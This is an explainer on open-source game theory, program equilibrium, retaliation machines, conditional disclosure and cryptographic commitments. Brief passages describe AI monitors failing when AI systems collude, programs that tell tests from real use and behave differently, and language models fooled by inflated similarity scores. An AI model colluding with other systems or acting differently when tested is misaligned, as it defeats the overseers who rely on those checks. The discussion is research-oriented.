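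The same holds for the attacker and defender in the earlier example, if a strike leaves the attacker at −50 whether or not it moved first. The defender can guarantee itself −10, the loss of its prize, by never striking, while the attacker can guarantee itself only −50. Peace gives each side 0, so some pair of programs sustains it. But the theorem also allows an unanswered attack, which gives the attacker 10 and the defender −10. If the attacker could also hand over tribute worth 30, there would be a third equilibrium in which it pays, since −30 is better than −50. The theorem therefore allows extortion as well as deterrence, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should expect.

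### Why exact matching is brittle

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra space. It would also defect against a program with the same logic in a different order, such as "if the two programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Oesterheld gives both examples in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026). Players can avoid the problem by agreeing on the text beforehand, but that is hard if they write long programs separately and at different times, and it would require two hostile governments to install the same software.

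A looser comparison of text can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the words they were looking for and defected anyway.

CliqueBot could instead carry a list of approved opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to do all the reasoning before the game about which opponents belong on it. They wanted a program that could determine whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent.

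### Cooperation by proof

The program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot can handle an opponent written in another programming language, because the proof concerns what the opponent's program does rather than how it is written.

When FairBot meets FairBot, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result isn't obvious, because if both defected, each would also have acted correctly, with no cooperation to prove.

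Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. Write PA ⊢ φ when PA proves the statement φ, and write □φ for the statement, inside PA, that φ has a proof. The theorem is:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

If PA can prove that a PA proof of φ would guarantee φ, then PA can prove φ. This condition is stronger than it looks, because PA can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

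Now let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the other does. Each program's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent will, and PA can read this off the code:

1. □A → B, and □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
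5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches can therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Many people expect an infinite regress, in which one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what programs like these would do, and about 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

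The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a self-referential sentence, Ψ, which is "if this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. From these two facts, PA can prove that both programs will cooperate, and a program that finds such a proof cooperates. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is Ψ itself, so the reasoning is a proof of Ψ. Ψ therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. The argument is finite, and neither program has to run the other.

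FairBot isn't strictly a working program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Critch and colleagues studied a version that stops after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. They named it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. A bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Critch had proved in 2019, implies that two DupocBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

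Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too long. The order doesn't affect the result, so a designer can put the right proof first, and both programs will then finish in a fraction of a second. In practice, an owner could send its rival a proof along with the code, and the rival would only have to check it.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though this rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. The reasoning that made cooperation self-fulfilling for DupocBot makes defection self-fulfilling here, because CupodBot acts on a proof of defection.

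Critch and colleagues warn that if two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, opening their workings to each other may lead to betrayal. They advise institutions to consider changing their policies before they do this, so that each cooperates when it has proof that the other will.

The outcome of DupocBot playing against CupodBot was an open problem until November 2026. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues then proved, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for any budget, which gives DupocBot a payoff of 4 and CupodBot a payoff of 0.

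The proof uses a formal system in which "cooperate" and "defect" are symbols for 0 and 1, but the axioms don't fix which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, and the statement DupocBot tries to prove into the one CupodBot tries to prove, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so both searches must fail. DupocBot then defects and CupodBot cooperates, as each does by default.

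With large budgets, the main match-ups come out as follows (C for cooperate, D for defect, the row program's action first):

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The work took about two months. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. A sceptic has to read only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean, since Lean has checked the rest.

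The Lean version settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that another search will find nothing. The project also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which shows that experts can misjudge even a program of a few lines that both sides can read in full. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and had said it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. With a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. A proof of its condition would make it defect, and once it defects, any statement that begins "if it cooperates" is trivially true. So a proof of the condition would make the condition true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to guarantee that such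 a proof exists.

### Running the opponent instead of reading it

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it, but if two programs run each other, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with the epsilon-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

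When two of these programs meet, each run either stops, with probability ε, or starts another run. The chain of runs eventually ends with probability 1. If ε is 5 per cent, it lasts 20 runs on average and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of going beyond 100. The last run always cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both players cooperate.

A player who defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. That is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is at most two-thirds. When ε is 5 per cent, defecting yields an average of 1.15.

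With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those may simulate two more, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

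### A retaliation machine as a program

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. DupocBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. The epsilon-grounded FairBot doesn't quite meet the definition, because it cooperates with a defector a few times in a hundred. It is still safe in the weaker sense that no opponent gains on average by defecting.

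Either idea can be turned into a deterrent. In a program game both sides act at once, so a retaliation machine has to learn from the rival's code what a real one would learn from its sensors. Two versions are possible. StrikeOnProof holds its fire unless it can prove that the rival will attack, like CupodBot. HoldOnProof strikes unless it can prove that the rival will wait, like DupocBot. They can be tested on rivals whose code is either clear or so tangled that no proof about it fits within the machine's budget:

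| Rival's program | StrikeOnProof | HoldOnProof |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, clear code | holds | holds |
| Attacks, clear code | strikes | strikes |
| Attacks, tangled code | holds | strikes |
| Waits, tangled code | holds | strikes |

A rival can beat StrikeOnProof and gain 10 by writing its attack in obscure enough code. This doesn't work against HoldOnProof, because a sound proof system can't prove that an attacker will wait. But HoldOnProof also strikes harmless rivals if their code is too obscure for it to find a proof, and then its owner loses 40 and the rival loses 50. HoldOnProof deters attacks by requiring proof that the rival will wait, so the rival has to open its own policy to inspection as well.

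If the rival waits whatever the defender does, the defender has no reason to install a machine, and the problem from Bagwell's game returns. Suppose instead that the rival waits only if it can prove that the machine would strike a program that always attacks. The rival would then attack if the building were empty. HoldOnProof would keep the peace and be worth installing as long as it cost less than 10. Because each side reads the other's code without error, the equilibrium doesn't collapse as it did under noisy inspection.

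However, a threat that fires by default can be harder for a rival to verify than one that fires on a positive finding. HoldOnProof strikes an attacker because its search finds nothing. To prove that the search will find nothing, the rival must rule out a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), since anything would follow from one. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the rival has to assume it. Duclaux and colleagues show that when both sides have limited budgets, proving that another search has failed can take more effort than the search itself, and nobody knows in general how much more.

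A machine based on simulation avoids some of this. Suppose it holds its fire 5 per cent of the time and otherwise runs the rival's program, striking if that program attacks. An attack is then worth 10 − 60 × 0.95, or −47, to the rival. Deterrence needs a strike probability above 1 in 6, as shown earlier, so the machine would still deter if it held its fire four times in five. It can also handle tangled code, as long as the code runs. But a rival that decides by tossing a coin may attack in the simulation and wait in reality, and so be struck without having attacked.

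All of these machines are vulnerable to interference. Against a rival with the nine-in-ten trick described earlier, HoldOnProof still orders a strike on every attacker and so meets the logical definition of unexploitable, but the rival again gains by attacking. The definition covers only the moves listed in the game, which don't include tampering with the machine.

### Programs that don't fit together or can't be read

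If rivals write their programs separately, they may choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that most of these methods are compatible. DupocBot and the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and both cooperate with a variant of DupocBot that needs only a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against programs that cooperate with everyone, whereas FairBot cooperates with them unnecessarily. PrudentBot therefore also requires proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An epsilon-grounded FairBot with ε at 5 per cent defects against such a program only 95 per cent of the time. A PrudentBot that requires 99 per cent will not cooperate with it, so the two programs lose nearly all the gain from cooperation, although both are meant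 to reward it. With a limited search budget, PrudentBot may even defect against DupocBot and its own copy, depending on the same open question about proof length.

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues observe that, for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. So a player who reveals its whole code lets others reward or punish any feature of it, however incidental. Oesterheld told Filan that "robustness" in this field is still an intuitive notion without a formal definition.

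Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. DupocBot defects against code it can't analyse, which rewards opponents for writing clearly but loses cooperation with well-meaning ones that don't. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of large neural networks, and they prefer simulation partly for this reason. Language models already play such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

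*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the program with a number that each player adjusts by learning. Each player's chance of cooperating rises with its own number and with the other player's number multiplied by a coupling γ. When γ is zero, neither player responds to the other. For the payoffs used here, if both players start by cooperating half the time, selfish learning moves them towards cooperation when γ exceeds one-third. At that starting point, raising one's own chance of cooperating lowers one's payoff by 1 per unit, while a rise in the other player's chance adds 3 per unit, so the two effects cancel when the other player's response is a third as strong.

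Simulations of four standard games closely matched the predicted thresholds. But when Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, the networks reached cooperation if they started above the threshold and did not reliably reach it if they started at zero. In this model, mutual transparency helps only players whose policies already respond to what they see. The model also assumes that each player can see all of the other's numbers, whereas Duclaux and colleagues examine programs that see only part of each other.

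### Racing to commit

In a program game both players submit their programs at the same moment, but real owners may not. If one player publishes first and the other reads that program before replying, the first can publish a program that cooperates 40 per cent of the time if it can prove that the opponent always cooperates, and always defects if it can't. The second player's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it 1.2 instead of 1. The first player then earns 3.6 instead of the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

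This gives both players a reason to hurry. If each rushes out the same demanding program without seeing the other's, each program searches for a proof that its opponent always cooperates. No such proof exists, so both defect and get 1. This is the kind of race Kokotajlo described.

A player can protect itself by deciding beforehand how it will answer demands, for example by adopting a program that defects against anyone who asks for more than equal cooperation. It loses 0.2 by turning down the 40 per cent offer, but the greedy player gets 1 instead of 3.6. A first mover who knew about this policy would do better to offer full cooperation and get 3. But it has to know before it commits, so the players now compete over who can first make a policy of refusing known.

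The proof-based programs don't settle this. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in games with several attractive outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining problem and offer no way to resolve it.

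## Revealing part of a policy, or revealing it on conditions

In a program game, each player hands over its entire source code, including any weakness a rival could find in it. A government with a retaliation machine would rather reveal less. Researchers have studied how much of the other's policy each side must see for commitment to work. They have also designed policies that release sensitive details only to an opponent whose own policy binds it not to misuse them.

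### One number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before acting, each policy receives only one piece of information about its opponent, a noisy number measuring how different the two policies are. A simple way to use this number is a threshold policy, which cooperates if the number is at most θ and defects otherwise.

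The payoffs are the same as in the last section: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one player defects. The difference between two threshold policies is the gap between their thresholds, and each player's report of it includes a uniform random error between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first player cooperates when its error is at most 1/4, which happens 25 per cent of the time. The second cooperates when its error is at most 1/2, which happens 50 per cent of the time.

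If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the true difference becomes 0.1. That player then defects 20 per cent of the time, and its opponent defects 10 per cent of the time. Each player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects, so the player who lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from its opponent's. Its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

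The opponent's defections rise half as fast as the player's own, so cooperation survives if the other side's cooperation is worth at least twice what a player gains by defecting. When that holds, two thresholds are in equilibrium if they are equal, above 0 and at most 1, or if both are so low that the players always defect. A shared threshold of 1.2 is not an equilibrium, because a player could drop to 1.0 and defect a fifth of the time without making the other defect. A shared threshold of 0.3 is stable, but both players cooperate only 30 per cent of the time. Neither gains by raising its threshold alone, because that only makes it look different from the other player.

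Noise does less harm here than in Bagwell's game, because each policy must act on the report whatever its owner believes. How often the players can cooperate still depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve and the other side's cooperation is worth exactly twice the gain from defecting, the players can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, players who see only a single number for how much their policies differ can sustain essentially every outcome possible under full transparency. A yes-or-no signal is enough. The proof uses one that is 0 if both players submitted the specified policies and 1 otherwise, much like CliqueBot's test for an exact copy. Neither player has to see the other's code, but something has to compare the two policies and report the result honestly. They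 suggest using a mediator, or evidence that both policies came from the same code base. A mediator would face the same suspicions as Coe and Vaynman's third-party inspector.

More natural measures of similarity rule out some unfair outcomes. Suppose the game is the same for both players, no policy is rated more similar to yours than an exact copy, and a large reported difference reveals little about the opponent. If one equilibrium is best for both players, it gives them equal payoffs, because a player who was getting less could copy the other's policy and do better. This excludes the bargain in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 40 per cent of the time. But an attacker and a defender have different options and different things to lose, so they learn much less from a measure of similarity than two players in the same position do.

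The learning experiments used a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means approximating a complicated mathematical function. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues first trained neural networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents. The networks then took turns improving their play against each other. They settled on partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over half the possible gain. In 26 runs without the initial training, the networks generally ended up defecting, and the average payoff was −5.26.

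The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. The first stage also taught them to distinguish copies of themselves from random opponents, but that may not help them recognise the kind of opponent a rival would build to exploit them, which is one trained to look similar and defect.

### Who computes the number

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models similarity scores before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at higher scores.

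Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If a player believes this and expects the other to defect otherwise, then with the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 3 times the score and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when the score exceeds one-third. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the owners, who choose their policies before any report arrives and know that the report will depend on what they choose.

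Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. Kundu and colleagues also let models judge similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, and the models consistently rated themselves as highly similar. An opponent that could inflate its score, or write reasoning that sounded familiar, could win cooperation and then defect. Although a similarity score reveals far less than a full inspection, it needs a trustworthy source just as much.

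### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues described partial transparency more generally. Each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each program its opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. At one extreme, the belief identifies the exact program, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so the players learn nothing and might as well choose actions directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both then defect.

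DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, needs a new rule here because its opponent's identity is now uncertain. The adapted version checks each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it can prove would cooperate if their own opponent's identity were fully revealed. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. If the belief gives 80 per cent to programs that pass this test and 20 per cent to one that always defects, it cooperates at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Unlike the original, the adapted DupocBot can cooperate with a defector if the belief is misleading.

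Duclaux and colleagues also identified a case in which partial information does not help. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but produces the same belief in its opponent. If both players can do this, single programs can sustain in equilibrium only the outcomes of the original game.

For the owner of a retaliation machine, this means that the kind of information it releases matters more than the amount. If an empty building would look the same to the rival, the rival has no reason to believe the machine exists, however many documents and photographs it receives. Evidence supports the threat only if it would look different when the machine would not strike. In principle, such evidence need not reveal where the sensors are or how the machine can fail.

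The simulations used a library of eight programs. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the other player −1. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They calculated the equilibria at each level of transparency and also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

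In simulations, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In one set, programs looked alike if they behaved alike against the rest of the library. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14, or at 0.07 if programs looked alike when their source code was similar. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

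These numbers apply to eight short programs that all have access to the library, and nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for governments or large neural networks. The numbers also depend on a particular answer to the open question about proof lengths from the last section. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps.

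Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer might want to limit, because cooperation between AI systems can be harmful. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking or debating another, and these methods fail if the systems collude. When each system would gain by reporting the other, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma represents this collusion. Two rivals trying to make peace would see the same results as a reason to reveal more.

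### Disclosure that depends on the other side's policy

In the models so far, something outside the players determines what each one learns. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the players' policies determine this instead. Each player has private information, such as the strength of its army, and submits a commitment device. The device examines the other players' devices, then determines what its owner will do and to whom it will disclose the owner's private information. A player may withhold information but can't disclose anything false.

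*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, works through an example in which two countries dispute some territory. The numbers below are invented but satisfy the example's conditions. The territory is worth 100, and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Country 2 is strong.

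Country 2 expects 60 from a war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Country 1 can offer 60, which either type would accept, and keep 40, or it can offer 20, which only a weak country 2 would accept. If it offers 20, country 1 gets 80 if country 2 is weak and 20 from war if country 2 is strong, for an average of 65. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and if country 2 is strong, they fight.

A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, but it also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed the army would discover which. A sneak attack on the right place would gain country 1 5 and cost country 2 15. An attack on the wrong place would cost country 1 10, so it won't attack without knowing. These are the results if country 2 is strong:

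| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, so they fight | 20 | 60 |
| Unconditional disclosure | 45 | 45 |
| Conditional disclosure | 30 | 70 |

If country 2 opens its bases unconditionally, country 1 offers 60, country 2 accepts, and country 1 then attacks the weak point. This leaves country 2 with 45, so it prefers to keep its bases closed and fight. With a conditional device, country 2 discloses only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offering 70 and leaving the weak point alone. Both countries then do better than in a war. A weak country 2 would also want the 70, but it can't fake the disclosure.

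DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general theorem for games with such devices. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some joint plan produces the payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a random signal that all players trust.
- Each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others joined in punishing it and kept their own information from it.

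Every efficient outcome that meets the second condition is therefore possible. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one player without harming another. An earlier theorem by Forges covered players who could commit but not disclose, and it also required that nobody would gain by misreporting their information. Verified disclosure removes that requirement.

Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would do so at once if it were strong. Country 1 would then conclude that a silent country 2 was weak, and neither a strong nor a weak country 2 would have to fight. The next section covers cryptographic methods for proving one fact without revealing another.

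Separation does not solve every problem. Suppose two firms privately value a prize at 0.8 and 0.4 in an auction where both bidders pay their bids. In one equilibrium, neither reveals its value, they bid 0.32 and 0.08, and their payoffs are 0.48 and −0.08. If conditional devices disclosed the values and gave the prize to the firm that valued it more, for a tiny bid, the payoffs would be almost 0.8 and 0. Neither firm risks exposing a weak point, yet both keep their values private unless disclosure comes with a binding agreement.

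### Conditional disclosure as a program

The devices in the proof recognise one another by exact identity, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that runs its counterpart instead. Cooper and colleagues point out that with two players it closely resembles the epsilon-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does in a simulation. The new program carries out the agreed plan where FairBot would cooperate, and punishes where FairBot would defect.

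Private information adds a step, because a program needs the others' information before it can carry out the plan. It therefore runs simulations to check first whether its counterpart will disclose, and then whether the counterpart will keep to the plan. A shared source of random numbers makes all the programs stop simulating together. The programs can't detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, since a program that could might keep to the plan in simulations and deviate from it in the real game.

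The early stops leave a small opening for exploitation. A player who cheats can gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by

1/(1 − ε)² − 1

which is about 11 per cent of that payoff when ε is 5 per cent and 2 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. A smaller ε is safer but slower. The programs finish once two early stops occur in a row, which takes roughly 400 levels of simulation at 5 per cent and 10,000 at 1 per cent. The program also discloses its secret unconditionally with probability ε. At 5 per cent, a rival that never intended to keep its promise would still learn the weak point about one time in twenty.

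### Whether the promise can itself be verified

Conditional disclosure works only if country 2 can confirm that country 1's device will govern what country 1 does. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that confirming this is a practical obstacle, and they regard the scheme as an ideal that present institutions and AI systems can't meet. Conditional disclosure raises the same three verification questions as a retaliation machine, but here they concern the party receiving the information.

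A promise not to use information is particularly hard to check. The device would have to control every force that could attack the weak point, including any that country 1 builds later. If country 1's generals read the inspectors' report, no program can make them forget it. Dividing the territory may take a day, but the promise must hold for as long as the secret is useful.

A country can tolerate some doubt about its rival's promise when the secret is minor. In the example, if country 2 discloses, it gets 70 if country 1 keeps its promise and 55 if country 1 takes the deal but attacks anyway, compared with 60 from war. Country 2 should disclose if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below two in three. But if an attack on the weak point lowered its payoff by 200 instead of 15, it could accept only a 5 per cent chance. A flaw that disables a nuclear deterrent is closer to the second case.

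If a player shares its source code, its counterpart may also be able to read the private information in it without disclosing anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for secrets, though this may be difficult in a neural network. They also propose a secure box in which copies of both agents inspect each other completely. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to release, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

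The box addresses the problem of the generals if the secret never leaves it. A copy of country 1's agent could, in principle, confirm that country 2 is strong and report only the agreed division. But both countries must trust the box's hardware and software, and believe that the agents outside will do what their copies agreed. Because the box makes no strategic decisions, the countries need to trust it less than a mediator that uses its own judgement. However, a hidden flaw in the box could expose both countries' secrets at once.

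*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes a method in which agents propose actions for the current situation without revealing what they would do in others. Each agent sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The system carries out the proposals if every agent commits; otherwise, they all choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The method suits deterrence less well, because a threat concerns a situation that has not yet happened. It also assumes that the system can enforce commitments, and rival states would have to arrange that enforcement themselves.

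### Running a policy without reading it

A rival could also test a policy by running it and observing the result. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to do this. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI assistant invest it. An honest company would share a $50,000 profit with her, but a dishonest one would take the whole $150,000. If Alice has no way to check, she keeps her money in the bank.

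Suppose that, for $7,000, Alice can run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Without the option to simulate, neither gained anything.

If simulation became cheaper, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate makes the company indifferent between honesty and cheating. The company would cheat less often instead. At $1,000 per simulation it would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, while above $20,000 this equilibrium disappears. There is always another equilibrium at these prices, in which Alice expects the company to cheat and doesn't check.

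Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can make both players better off whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, provided the simulation uses few enough resources. In other cases, it can do harm. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the player running the simulation can benefit.

Simulation can also destroy cooperation by revealing a secret. In another example, two partners can start a business worth 100 to each. One of them would then protect the profits with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the other partner doesn't try to steal the money. But if that partner can easily simulate the choice of password, it will learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

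This example depends on the simulation predicting even random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines simulations that reveal only the probabilities of those choices, and finds that they are neither always better nor always worse for the players overall. They can increase cooperation if the player deciding whether to trust has options between full trust and none, but not if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, as happens when a machine retaliates.

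If a rival could run a retaliation machine freely, the machine would leak more than a password would. Suppose its threshold is a fixed number between 0 and 10. Testing that threshold with real seizures risks a real strike, but in a sandbox the rival could try 5, then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests would locate the threshold to within 0.01. The rival could also try thousands of disguised attacks until one brought no response.

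The owner could instead allow only a few approved tests, such as one simulated full-scale attack. That would hide most of the policy, but the owner could then build a machine that recognises the approved tests and behaves differently otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues likewise argue that testing an AI system deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish the tests from real use. Kovařík and colleagues add that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after the test. To be convincing, a test would have to use realistic sensor data that the owner could not predict. But the more such tests the rival runs, the more it learns about which attacks the machine would miss.

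## Proving a fact about a policy while hiding the rest

Instead of letting a rival test the machine, its owner can use cryptography to prove chosen facts about the policy while hiding the rest. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of numbers that fixes the policy without revealing it. It can later give the rival a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the rival that a statement about the policy is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea of zero-knowledge proofs to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. If such proofs covered everything a rival needs to check, the trade-off between transparency and security would disappear.

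### Sealing a number

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) explains commitment with a guessing game. The first player secretly picks one of two options and seals the choice in an envelope. The second player then picks an option too. The first player can either open the envelope, winning if the choices differ, or destroy it and lose. Players who are far apart can use a string of digits instead of an envelope. The string must be "hiding", meaning the second player can't read the choice from it, and "binding", meaning the first player can't change the choice later.

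Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, make such envelopes out of remainders. A toy version uses the number 23. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 becomes 4. The powers of 2 and of 3 then run through the same ten numbers in different orders:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
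| **Power of 2** | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **Power of 3** | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

To seal a 0, the owner picks a secret exponent at random and publishes 2 raised to that exponent, modulo 23. To seal a 1, it uses 3 instead of 2. Suppose it seals a 1 with the exponent 5 and publishes 13. The rival can't tell which number is inside, because modulo 23, 13 is both the fifth power of 3 and the seventh power of 2. To open the envelope, the owner reveals the 1 and the 5, and the rival checks that 3⁵ gives 13.

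To pass the 1 off as a 0, an owner would have to find the 7. In this example the owner can read it from the table. Real systems use enormous primes, and cryptographers believe that nobody can then find the exponent in a reasonable time, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. An owner who knew how the two bases were related (here, 3 is the eighth power of 2) could also cheat, so the owner mustn't choose them. In the scheme of Canetti and colleagues, the bases come from a public random source.

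### Proving what an envelope holds

The simplest claim to prove is that the owner knows which power of 3 gives 13. A method Schnorr published in 1991 proves this without revealing the exponent. The powers repeat every eleven steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is done modulo 11.

1. The owner picks a random number, say 4, and sends 3⁴, which is 12.
2. The rival sends a random challenge, say 6.
3. The owner multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent and adds its random number, which gives 6 × 5 + 4 = 34. It sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 1.

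The rival checks that 3¹ equals 12 × 13⁶. Both come to 3, so it accepts.

An owner who could answer two different challenges after the same first message could work out the exponent from those answers. An owner who doesn't know the exponent can therefore prepare for only one challenge. The chance that the rival picks that challenge is 1 in 11 in the toy example and negligible with large primes.

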